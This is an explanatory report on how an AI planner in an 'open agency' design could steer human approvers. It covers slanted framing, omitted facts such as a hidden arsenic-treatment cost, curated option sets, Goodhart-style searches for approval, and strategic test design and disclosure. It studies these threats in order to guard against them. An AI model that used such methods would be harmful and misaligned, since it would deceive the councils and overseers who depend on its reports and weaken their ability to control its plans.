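# Manipulation of human approvers through the presentation of AI-generated plans

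## How AI planners propose and humans approve

In some proposals for using very capable AI safely, AI systems write plans and people decide which, if any, to carry out. This is meant to keep people in control even of systems that know far more than they do. But people read a description of each plan, usually written by the system that devised it. Without disobeying anyone, that system could steer their decision through its wording, the facts it mentions, and the alternatives it presents alongside the plan.

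In this report, the planner is the AI system that writes a plan and its description, and the approver is the person or committee that accepts, rejects or chooses among plans. The presentation of a plan is everything about it that the approver sees: its wording, order, detail and length, and the other plans offered with it.

### The open agency model

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) describes the arrangement in general terms, as an alternative to a picture that has long shaped discussion of AI's dangers. In the older picture, a single agent both plans and acts. Its goals and plans are internal, and the plans may be unreadable and effectively secret. The agent carries them out itself, against opposition if necessary, and humans may have had only one chance to set its goals. An open agency divides planning and acting among separate systems, much as a large organisation divides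 work among departments.

An imaginary town of 40,000 people has a reservoir that runs low in dry summers. The council wants a secure supply and has £40 million to spend. In an open agency, the goal is part of a prompt that people give to generative models from outside, which may also include budget limits, rough sketches or precedents. Several models respond with different plans: drill new wells for £25 million, lay a pipeline from a river in the next valley for £38 million, or repair the leaking mains for £22 million. Critics, which are AI systems that find and state faults in plans, then help compare the proposals. One might notice that the pipeline budget omits the cost of pumping. The council chooses a plan, and other systems carry it out in small steps, each with its own schedule and budget. Independent monitors compare the results with the forecast and send the plan back for revision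 when the two diverge.

Drexler had large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and thought a single agent was adequate for driving a car or playing a board game. He also noted that people already use AI in roughly the way he described when they ask for travel plans and then let a system make the bookings.

Drexler wrote little about the human choice in the 2023 post. He described combining human guidance with delegation, and selecting plans with the aid of evaluation mechanisms. In the comments, one reader had assumed that real people would decide each time, while another thought an AI model could do the evaluation by checking plans against people's preferences. Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is clearer. In it, competing models generate the plans, and humans choose among them with advice from AI systems on problems and trade-offs.

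Drexler notes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. The planner that writes up the wells may therefore have more expertise than anybody in the town, both in hydrology and in how councillors read reports. Safety has to come from the structure. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* states that trustworthiness should emerge from how tasks and governance fit together, without any guarantee that every component is reliable. An important part of that structure is a human decision based on documents a planner wrote.

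Drexler argues that this decision is protected partly by the visibility of plans in an open agency. Other components must be able to execute a plan from its description, and humans may be able to read it too, "with caveats". He adds in a footnote that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. In a separate comment, he said that interpretability matters more for proposals than for the processes that develop them, which makes the description even more important. Rejecting badly explained plans is a sensible way to filter out obscure ones, but it does nothing against an explanation that is clear and slanted. It could even favour such a plan over a better one that its planner explained clumsily. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that a fluent rationale may increase acceptance of a recommendation without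 faithfully identifying its basis.

One commenter on Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* said that having a written plan is not enough by itself. Another argued that even a system of mostly well-behaved parts would face immense pressure toward larger budgets. The reply was that there is also pressure in the other direction, because every deceptive answer leaves a record and people will stop using a model once they catch it deceiving them. This assumes that someone catches the deception, which is much easier when a statement is false than when it is true but misleading. People also disagree about whether a plan generator would favor descriptions that win approval in the first place.

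The name "open agency" also refers to a more mathematical design. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), by David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposes that AI systems help people build a formal model of the world and state their requirements in the model's language. Software would then prove bounds on how a policy performs in that model before stakeholders review it. People would rely on a proof instead of the prose that Drexler's council relies on. They would still have to understand what the proof was about, and davidad warned that reading a language model's output is no substitute for that understanding. In March 2024 he marked the draft as largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, his programme at ARIA, a British government research funder.

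That programme has since moved further from the approval of plans. Its new director is Nora Ammann, with davidad as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann sets aside the original aim of building consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verifying "gatekeeper", because timely international agreement on one has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme now concentrates on tools for formal verification and on cybersecurity, where it funds eight projects. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which humans must still understand and audit.

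### Three channels of influence

In the town example, the planner's description could favour the wells through framing, selective detail or the choice of options it presents.

Framing means describing the same facts in different words or against a different reference point. The planner can write that the wells will meet demand in nineteen summers out of twenty, or that the town will run short one summer in twenty. It can present the wells as £13 million cheaper than the pipeline or as £25 million more expensive than doing nothing. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) notes some evidence that patients more readily choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate.

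Writers cannot avoid framing, since even a surgeon who gives both figures must give one of them first. Some defenders of "nudges" (subtle, non-coercive influences on a choice) conclude that deliberate framing is therefore not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against this with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers there cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that hardly excuses a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out through the closing doors.

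Selective detail means stating only true facts but leaving out those that would change the decision. The planner correctly gives the cost, capacity and completion date of the wells, but omits that the water will need treatment for arsenic from the tenth year, at a further £12 million. Including treatment, the wells cost £37 million, compared with £22 million for the mains. Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even though every disclosed fact is true. Checking the document line by line would reveal no errors, so somebody has to know, or think to ask, what is missing.

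The option set is the list of plans, including doing nothing, from which the approver chooses. If one planner supplied all three proposals, it could replace the mains repair with a £90 million desalination plant. Only the wells and the pipeline would then fit the budget, and the wells would look like the prudent choice. Having several planners should make this harder, since another planner may well propose the mains repair. But some process still determines which proposals reach the council, and Drexler expects an open agency to discard most of what its models generate, so an approver can compare only the proposals that remain.

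### Manipulation, persuasion and error

A planner that argues for the wells with relevant facts and sound evidence influences the council, but it is doing what the council asked. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) calls this rational persuasion, in which the persuader's goals are transparent and the attempt succeeds only if the evidence withstands scrutiny. The paper defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

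Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts into three groups, which define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes cases that are difficult for each. Nagging, for instance, is usually manipulative but never hidden.

Changes to the option set are hard to classify under these definitions. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from nudging, which alters the setting in which a person chooses, but dropping the mains repair from the list also alters that setting. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that manipulation perverts the way a person decides rather than interfering with their options. It is unclear whether the planner has interfered with the council's options, because the council can still repair its mains but has no document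 that mentions the possibility.

Error needs to be treated separately from manipulation. If a planner estimates that the ground will yield nine million litres of water a day and the true figure is six, the council may choose badly even though nothing has steered it. Mirsky and colleagues insist on distinguishing failures of reliability from strategic deception. The distinction matters in practice because better hydrology would correct the estimate but would not help with a planner that has the arsenic data and leaves it out.

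An AI planner can mislead people without intending to, an important case that falls between honest error and deliberate manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, even without any scheme, because its rewards tend to depend on what people do. Intent requires more than an incentive. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes up a test under which a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. A system that fails this test may still manipulate people incidentally.

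Suppose that training rewarded a planner each time a council approved its plan, and that plans with short sections on risk won approval more often. The planner would learn to write short sections on risk. It could do so without representing the councillors or their weaknesses, and the arsenic would still go unmentioned. The definition that Akbulut and colleagues use requires a deliberate attempt, so this would not count as manipulation, even though the town would be no better off.

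The same paper distinguishes harm in the process from harm in the outcome. According to the paper, manipulation always harms the process because it tries to subvert a person's deliberation. It harms the outcome only if it changes what the person believes or does and the change is against the person's interests. For someone responsible for a water supply, the outcome matters most, and they can study it without settling what the planner intended.

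### What would count as steering the choice

Many proposed safeguards add another AI system. This can be a critic, which assesses the plan without proposing its own, or a rival planner, which gains if the approver chooses its plan instead. The rival therefore has a reason to point out harms that the first plan leaves out. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, the person or model that chooses between the answers in an experiment and stands in for the approver. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. These arrangements assume that the systems do not collude, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* expects their opposing roles to prevent collusion.

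To tell whether any of this works, one can compare the approver's choice with the choice the same council would make from a neutral description. Such a description gives the risk both as successes and as failures, includes every fact the planner knows that would change the decision, and lists the feasible alternatives, including doing nothing. No description can be perfectly neutral, as the surgeon's two figures illustrate, but a tolerable approximation is enough. The best conceivable plan is the wrong standard, because the council might miss it through its own misjudgement or because no planner thought of it.

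The slant in the planner's document is worrying if it leads the council to choose a worse plan than a neutral document would have. For example, the council might drill wells, and later have to pay to deal with arsenic, when it would otherwise have repaired its mains. If the council would have chosen the wells from either document, the slant did not affect the decision. If honest advocacy persuaded it to choose a better plan, the presentation helped. Studies therefore need to compare the plan an approver chooses with the one they would have chosen from a neutral description.

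## The argument that searching for approved plans finds persuasive ones

A plan's description can be slanted even if nobody intended it. When a planner searches many possible plans for one that people will approve, some of the high-scoring plans are good and others only look good. Few people who have discussed this argument deny this. The disagreement is about how bad the winning plan would be, and whether any way of building capable AI avoids the problem.

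### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made the argument about whole futures. He imagined people confining a malicious superintelligent AI and asking it only to design future worlds, with instructions for creating each one. If the people approve of a world, they follow its instructions. The AI must do this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to present. Armstrong called the kind of world it would present a siren world, which looks irresistible on inspection but conceals terrible features.

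The inspectors' values, measures and any clever checks they can think of are together far simpler than a world, which leaves plenty of room to put suffering where nobody will look. The deception can also be subtle. Armstrong described a world that seems strange and wrong at first, but inspectors who study it more closely feel they understand their own values better, and they find each doubt settled as it arises.

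Armstrong then removed the AI from the story. Any siren world that a malicious designer could find is already among the possible worlds, so a thorough enough search for the best-looking one may come across it. Good worlds may greatly outnumber siren worlds, since hiding misery takes extra machinery, but Armstrong saw another danger in what he called marketing worlds. A marketing world scores highest on inspection because everything in it serves to impress the inspector, though it contains no hidden evil. For example, a world where people kept announcing that they were happy in case someone was watching would probably score better than an ordinary happy world, where people don't do this. Extra layers of checking do not help much, because the search then favours worlds that pass every layer.

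The same thing can happen with a report on a town's water supply. A planner could write a thousand versions of the case for new wells, score each with a model of how councillors respond, and submit the one that scores highest. That version would probably make some good points about wells and have a short section on risk.

Armstrong proposed searching less. People could choose at random among the worlds they find acceptable, or take the first acceptable one, as a commenter suggested. They could also search a limited sample, though a small one may contain nothing worth having. His most practical suggestion was to consider only the worlds that follow from 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions, such as which charities to support. That gives about 33 million worlds, probably too few to include a marketing world. He called it "absolutely crucial" that none of the decisions involve switching on an AI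 that itself optimises for the inspectors' criteria, a condition that a planner searching for approval breaks from the start.

Another commenter objected that a narrower search need not contain a larger share of good worlds. If the whole space is cut into small pieces, the average piece has the same share as the whole. Armstrong answered that the share matters less than whether the sample contains any siren worlds, because any siren world in the sample would rank first. If one world in 10<sup>100</sup> is acceptable and one in 10<sup>120</sup> is a siren world, a random sample of 10<sup>102</sup> worlds would contain about a hundred acceptable worlds and have about a one in 10<sup>18</sup> chance of containing a siren world.

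The commenter found this clarifying but raised a second objection, which is harder to answer. If, among acceptable worlds, how good a world looks is unrelated to how good it is, then the best-looking one is on average as good as one picked at random. A strong search would waste effort but do no damage. Armstrong needs a further assumption to show that it does damage, such as that the features that make a world look good tend to make it worse.

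### How much quality a search for approval gains

The disagreement is easier to see in a simple model where the approval a plan receives equals its quality plus its appeal. Appeal is anything that raises or lowers approval without bearing on the plan's quality. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* uses a model of this kind. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In its simplest form, which the paper calls "regressional Goodhart", selecting for a high score selects for the error in the score as well as for the goal.

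Suppose that quality and appeal are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that approval is their sum. The planner generates 100 plans and submits the one with the highest approval. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected largest of n standard normal draws as roughly (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>, which is about 2.5 for n = 100. Approval has variance 2, so the submitted plan's approval averages 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5. Quality and appeal each contribute about 1.8 of this.

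If appeal has variance 4 instead, approval has variance 5 and the winning plan's approval averages 5.6. Quality and appeal contribute in proportion to their variances, so quality accounts for a fifth of the total, about 1.1, and appeal accounts for about 4.5.

| Variance of appeal | Plans searched | Winner's average quality | Winner's average appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (approval matches quality) | 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
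| 1 | 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| 4, and better plans have less appeal | 100 | −0.9 | 4.4 |

The first row shows what would happen if every plan came with a neutral description. A plan with quality 2.5 is better than 99% of the plans in the pool, and one with quality 1.1 is better than about 87%. The search for approval therefore finds a good plan, but a worse one than it would find with neutral descriptions. Searching more plans raises quality slowly. With appeal at variance 4, the planner would have to search roughly 60 million plans to reach the quality it would get from searching 100 with neutral descriptions.

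So far this supports the commenter, since the winner is better than a random plan in every row except the last, where quality and appeal are no longer independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyze such cases mathematically in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Let a be the variance of quality, b the variance of appeal and c their covariance, which is negative when better plans tend to have less appeal. Among plans whose approval exceeds a high threshold m, average quality is close to m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that quality varies more than appeal (a > b), which makes the fraction positive, so average quality keeps rising with m.

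If appeal varies more than quality, c can fall below −a, which makes the fraction negative. In the last row of the table, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so the fraction is −1/4 and the winning plan is on average worse than about four-fifths of the plans the planner considered. The condition that c is below −a is one precise version of the assumption behind Armstrong's argument. It could hold if planners worked hardest on the descriptions of their weakest plans, or if money for the visible parts of a scheme came out of the budget for pumps.

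Even when searching harder keeps improving the quality of plans, approval becomes a poor guide to which of the highest-scoring plans are best. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that in the normal case the correlation between score and goal approaches zero among the highest scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had shown in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this correlation approaches zero extremely slowly when errors are independent.

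### If a few descriptions are extremely persuasive

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. Persuasiveness could instead have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most descriptions have a modest effect and a few have an enormous one. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when options are selected for an increasingly high sum of true value and independent error. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options grows without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the tail of value, the average value falls back to that of an option picked at random. In the second case, a planner would end up with a highly persuasive report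 on an ordinary plan.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang model a choice among proposals, with strategic plans as one of their examples. When the score's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, they find a negative correlation between score and goal among the top scorers, so being more selective makes the result worse. As a rough guide, they suggest that if score and goal have an overall correlation of ρ, selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, that threshold is the top 14%. Safely choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. In the second row of the table above, the correlation between approval and quality is only 0.71.

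Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider a goal with an upper limit, which suits a water supply better because a plan for one town can only be so good. With exponentially distributed errors, quality rises at first and then levels off, after which further search neither helps nor harms. They also construct a much worse case, in which the largest errors tend to occur on the poorest options, so quality falls to its minimum as the score rises.

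It is unclear which of these cases resembles people reading plans. Kwa and colleagues looked at two reward models, which are AI models that score text in place of human raters. One model's scores for 16,000 passages written by a chatbot were approximately normal, but its scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret. Kwa and colleagues take the results as a sign that the errors are light-tailed, but they expect the errors to depend on true value. The passages were short, and a councillor reading a long engineering proposal may make quite different mistakes.

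Light-tailed errors that average zero do not guarantee safety either. Suppose approvers judge exceptional plans perfectly but overrate or underrate ordinary ones by more than the plans differ in quality. The highest scores then go mostly to ordinary plans that happened to be greatly overrated, and searching harder does not fix this.

### Turner's argument and Shah's replies

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, criticised a more specific design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor cares only about getting a high grade. A planner that wanted only approval would fit this description.

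Turner illustrated the problem with a mother whose son is neglecting his schoolwork. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing what she would judge to be working hard. At first the two versions behave alike. As the second gets to know his mother better, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and rates plans a little higher if they involve spending time near the teacher, so he works a bit less and does more of that. Eventually he becomes far cleverer than she is and discovers that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make her give a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The son who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a pattern.

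The argument is about what a system aims at after training, and Turner did not object to using grades during training. He also accepted some uses of a grader. For example, someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not pursuing high ratings for their own sake. The danger is also smaller if the actor has few possible actions. But Turner thought that an actor free to write three paragraphs of English would have enough room to find descriptions that exploit its evaluator, and a plan for a reservoir is usually longer than that.

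Turner was about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He argued that if the inventor of a plan knows how the checker works and designs plans to defeat it, checking loses the advantage many people hope it has, which is being easier than inventing.

One commenter compared the situation to grant-making. Funders know that some of the many applications they read were written specifically to win them over, and they try to improve their checks, but nobody concludes that grant-making is doomed. Turner agreed that this makes sense in a world that already contains such applicants, but said it would be unwise to create more of them. This seems right as advice to AI developers, who have some control over what a planner aims at. A town council that buys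 a planner from one of them has much less control, and its position is closer to that of the funders.

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, thought the argument was important but rejected the conclusion that people should abandon such designs. Any system capable enough to help must select strongly among plans, and in nearly every promising proposal humans provide the information about which plans are good. A system that selects plans by a human's evaluation may exploit errors in that evaluation, but errors can also enter when people instil values in the system instead. For example, a trainer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards the system may create a system that values pictures of diamonds. Similarly, a son brought up to value hard work may come to value difficulty, and take harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

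Turner replied that instilled values can be somewhat wrong without causing disaster. A system that values diamonds tries to avoid mistakes about what counts as a diamond, whereas a system that values high grades looks for grading mistakes in its favour. Shah was not convinced, because he thought a system with slightly wrong values would also pursue them hard. He also argued that a grader only has to be good enough that the actor cannot exploit it, and that a good grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan and even the model's training history. The approver in an open agency typically sees much less.

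Neither settled the matter, and part of the disagreement depends on how hard the system optimises. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes the concern seriously but finds it less worrying for AI systems with intermediate capabilities, because people do not need to build systems whose long-term goals they would be happy to see optimised extremely hard.

Shah's reply about small numbers of plans matters most for a human approver. Turner pointed out that people usually consider two or three plans instead of searching the whole space. Shah answered that this does not in itself make the process safe, because the plans are presumably not random, and one has to ask how they came about.

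In the model above, suppose a council chooses among three plans by approval, and appeal has variance 4. If the three are random drafts, the winner has an average quality of about 0.4 and an average appeal of about 1.5. Now suppose each plan is the best of 1,000 drafts, which its planner scored with an accurate model of the council's approval. The councillors still see three plans, but they are effectively choosing from 3,000 drafts, and the winner has an average quality of about 1.6 and an average appeal of about 6.3. If the planners had scored their drafts by quality instead, each plan would have had an average quality of about 3.2 and no more appeal, on average, than a random draft.

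Armstrong's remedy therefore works only if it limits the planner's search as well as the approver's. An approver who reads only a few plans cannot tell from them how many drafts the planner discarded, or why.

### How little a choice among plans conveys

A commenter on Drexler's 2023 post doubted, for a different reason, that choosing among plans gives people much control. A choice among n options conveys at most log₂ n bits of information. Reading proposals takes time, so the commenter took four billion as a generous upper limit on the number of proposals people could consider. Picking one of those conveys about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a proposal for an advanced task would contain kilobytes.

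Real approvers consider far fewer plans. A choice among three plans conveys about 1.6 bits, and a decision to accept or reject a single plan conveys at most one. If a council accepts 95% of the plans it sees, its decisions average about 0.3 bits each. A five-kilobyte plan contains 40,000 bits, so the planner decides nearly everything in it, including how deep to drill and who pays if the water needs treatment.

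The number of bits in a choice does not measure its importance, though. Choosing between wells and a pipeline takes one bit and determines whether the town spends £25 million or £38 million, while thousands of bits in the document may encode phrasing that makes no difference. The argument is stronger when the council cares about many separate features of a plan. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, and a council given three plans can choose from only three of those combinations. If all three plans leave out something important, the council cannot get it by choosing among them.

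In Drexler's design, human preferences also enter before the choice, through the prompt. For example, a budget of £40 million rules out a £90 million desalination plant before planning begins. Training on large amounts of human writing also gives a model information about preferences the prompt doesn't state, including that towns do not want arsenic in their water.

The commenter suggested replacing selection with repeated feedback. A system could generate two versions, ask which is better, and use the answer to produce two more. After four billion versions, it would have gathered two billion bits instead of 32. No council could make that many comparisons, but a planner would still learn much more from twenty rounds of written comments than from one vote.

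Feedback has a drawback here because it teaches the planner about the council as well as the water supply. If councillors prefer the version with the shorter risk section, the planner cannot tell from their answer whether they want a less risky scheme or would rather read less about risk. A planner that learns from such answers can make its plans both better and more appealing, and the balance between the two depends on how well the councillors can tell quality from appeal.

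### Whether a generative model needs to seek approval

Most of these arguments concern a planner that searches for plans that will be approved, which the generative models in Drexler's design need not do. In his comments, Drexler stresses that training a model to predict text optimises it to match its training data, and does not create the incentives that come with maximising a reward. A pure predictor asked for ten water plans would produce ten typical examples, and would have no incentive to get the council to choose one of them.

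This answers part of the argument. If the planner does not search for approval, it does not discard thousands of drafts to produce each plan, and the strength of the selection depends only on the reviewers. If appeal has a variance of 4, the plan that reviewers rate highest out of ten random ones would have quality of about 0.7 and appeal of about 2.8. The reviewers would still be selecting partly for appeal, as Armstrong's search does without a designer. The plans would also contain some salesmanship, because the human writing that the model imitates includes bids and grant applications by people who badly wanted approval. Drexler acknowledges that language models can simulate people with aims of their own, including people who threaten their enemies.

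The larger difficulty is that developers usually train models to do more than predict. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect human ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. Drexler suggests in a footnote that methods like RLHF could fit models to their roles in an open agency, where the structure would limit the harm from any remaining misalignment. But if the raters judge plans by their descriptions, RLHF rewards appeal as well as quality, and Drexler's point about the incentives of pure predictors no longer applies to the planner.

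RLHF normally includes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to keep the trained model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can stay arbitrarily close to the original and earn an arbitrarily high average reward while being no more useful than before. Such a model occasionally produces outputs with enormous scores, which raise the average. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, the penalty does allow good results, so its effectiveness depends on what kind of mistakes the raters make.

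RLHF therefore weakens Drexler's case without showing that a trained planner has approval as its goal. Turner insists that rewards shape a system's habits and need not become its goal. Training might leave a planner with only a habit of writing short risk sections, and training experiments can measure how strong such habits become. This habit would slant every report in much the same way, so a council could learn to ask for a fuller account of the risks. A planner that searched for approval would adapt its next report to that request.

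## Formal models of a single planner facing an approver

Searching for plans that win approval does harm when approvers mistake appealing plans for good ones. Economists have studied a case that is harder for the planner, in which the approver does not make this mistake, knows exactly what the planner wants, and draws every inference the evidence allows. Presentation can still affect the decision, because the planner may control which evidence exists, how much of it the approver sees, and which alternatives the approver has.

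### Choosing the test

Suppose the council thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the plan for new wells is sound, meaning the ground can supply enough water. Approving an unsound plan would be as bad as rejecting a sound one, so the council approves only if it puts the chance at 0.5 or more. Without further evidence, it rejects the plan. The planner wants approval either way and does not yet know whether the plan is sound. It can propose a test, such as pumping a trial borehole for a few weeks, and must report the result truthfully.

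A perfect test would lead to approval 30% of the time. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that the planner can raise this to 60% with a less accurate test. The planner's best test passes every sound plan and 3/7 of unsound ones. A short pumping test in a wet spring might work like this, since good ground would always pass and poor ground sometimes would. The paper uses the same numbers for a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to put before a judge.

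Out of 100 such plans, 30 are sound, and all of them pass. Of the 70 unsound plans, 3/7, or 30, also pass. A council that sees a pass therefore raises its estimate of the probability that the plan is sound from 0.3 to exactly 0.5, and approves. The 40 plans that fail are all unsound. The approval rate rises from 0 to 60%, and half the approved plans are unsound. The council knows all this, including why the planner chose the test, but it cannot do better by rejecting a plan that passes.

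If the test passes a fraction x of unsound plans, the chance that a passing plan is sound is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7x). This is at least 0.5 only if x is at most 3/7, so a laxer test would get no plans approved. More generally, a rational council's estimates must average out to its starting estimate, here 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the chance of reaching a threshold t cannot exceed 0.3/t.

The test does not make the council's decisions more accurate. With it, the council decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, approving 30 sound plans and rejecting 40 unsound ones. It would also be right 70 times if it rejected every plan without a test. The council could do much better by approving a plan only when the chance that it is sound is at least 0.9. The planner would then have to propose a test that passes only 1/21 of unsound plans, and the council would decide correctly about 97% of the time. This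 rule is hard to keep to because it requires the council to reject plans that it thinks are probably sound.

If the council had initially put the probability that a plan was sound at 0.6, it would have approved without any evidence. The planner would then do best to propose no test, and 40% of approved plans would be unsound.

These results depend on commitment, which means that the council knows which test the planner chose and receives the result undistorted. If the planner could announce a pass regardless of the result, it would always do so, and the council would ignore the announcement. Kamenica and Gentzkow think the assumption is reasonable where the law requires disclosure, as with American prosecutors who hold evidence favourable to the accused, or where researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. They also prove that the outcome stays the same if the planner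 may conceal results, as long as the council knows which test was run and can verify whatever the planner reports. The planner cannot do better without commitment, so 60% is the upper limit for any way of informing a rational council that starts at 0.3.

Making planners register their tests in advance stops them from hiding bad results, but it also makes a weak test credible enough to get unsound plans approved. The council would be safer choosing the test itself, if it knew enough hydrology.

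A planner can win approval even when the test report is only partly credible. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies official reports that an interested party sometimes manages to replace with its own message. Suppose the planner could secretly replace the test report one time in five. It could make up for the lost credibility by proposing a stricter test, which passes 2/7 of unsound plans, and would still win approval 60% of the time. If it could replace the report more than 3/7 of the time, the council would not trust even a perfect test enough to approve any plan.

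The planner also needs to know the council's starting estimate. Its best test takes the council exactly to the threshold, so a small misjudgement can lose the approval. If the council actually started at 0.25, a pass would raise its estimate only to about 0.44, and it would never approve. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the usual assumption that the persuader knows the starting estimate. A planner unsure of it would have reason to propose a more informative test as a margin of safety, while one with an accurate model of the councillors would not.

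### What silence reveals

Often the planner already has the facts and only decides which to share with the approver. Economists study this with disclosure games, in which an informed party may withhold information but cannot lie.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and they can check any claim after the sale. If the label promises at least six apples, they conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

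The same reasoning could lead the planner to disclose the arsenic. Suppose the council knows that the planner has tested the water, and thinks treatment is equally likely to cost nothing, £4 million, £8 million or £12 million. If planners always stayed silent about their results, the council would expect a cost of £6 million. Planners that had found a cost of nothing or £4 million would then gain by saying so. The council would now take silence to mean £8 million or £12 million, or £10 million on average, so planners that had found £8 million would disclose it too. Only the £12 million result would be left, and hiding it would gain nothing because the council would infer it from the silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

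In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version for a salesman with many pieces of data about a product. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the buyer's decision. Milgrom pointed out that the assumptions are strong, because the buyer can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

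According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), small disclosure costs need not prevent full disclosure, as long as revealing the truth, after costs, never leaves anyone worse off than being thought the worst possible type. But some facts are very hard to convey. Grossman's example is a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers would take years of medical training to explain to a patient. The doctor could say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" instead, but nobody can easily check that. A planner that knows far more than its approvers will have many facts that are this hard to convey.

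A yes-or-no vote also weakens the planner's incentive to disclose. Milgrom's salesman sells a little more whenever the buyer's opinion improves, so good news is always worth revealing. Once a council intends to approve, the planner gains nothing from further good news. Suppose there are ten equally likely types of ground, three of which suit the wells. The planner knows the type and can prove any true statement about it. It could prove that the ground is one of six types, three good and three bad. The council would then put the probability that the ground is suitable at 0.5 and approve. A planner that made this statement whenever it was true would win approval 60% of the time, as before, but without committing to a test.

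*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) proves that in a broad class of disclosure games, equilibria without commitment can approximate any outcome achievable with commitment. Full disclosure is another possible equilibrium in the example. The council can help bring it about by treating every vague answer as a bad one, which gives planners with good ground a reason to be exact.

### Facts the approver does not know exist

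So far the council has known that the planner tested for arsenic. Suppose instead that the council thinks there is only an even chance of this, and that a planner without a test cannot prove that it has none. Silence could come from a planner with nothing to report, or from one that found a cost of £8 million or £12 million, so the council would respond to silence by estimating the cost at £7.3 million. Planners that had found £4 million would still publish, but one that had found £12 million could hide more than a third of the cost. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this pattern in several earlier models, in which unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and its holder cannot prove a lack of it.

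If the council has never thought of arsenic, it infers nothing from the planner's silence about it. It budgets nothing for treatment, so a planner that knows the cost is £12 million can hide the full amount. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) analyses a buyer who does not know that a product rating exists. The missing rating does not change the buyer's beliefs, so every seller with a below-average rating prefers to leave it out. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) also includes a case where the informed party earns more by choosing a contract that keeps the other side unaware of a possibility.

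This is the usual situation for people who rely on a planner because it knows more than they do. One commenter on *Bayesian Persuasion*, a forum post that applies the model from Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper of the same name to persuasive AI, expected that listing the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. The council could assume that every plan has serious problems it hasn't thought of. But it would not know how much to allow for them, and it would penalise honest planners too, because they cannot prove they have disclosed everything.

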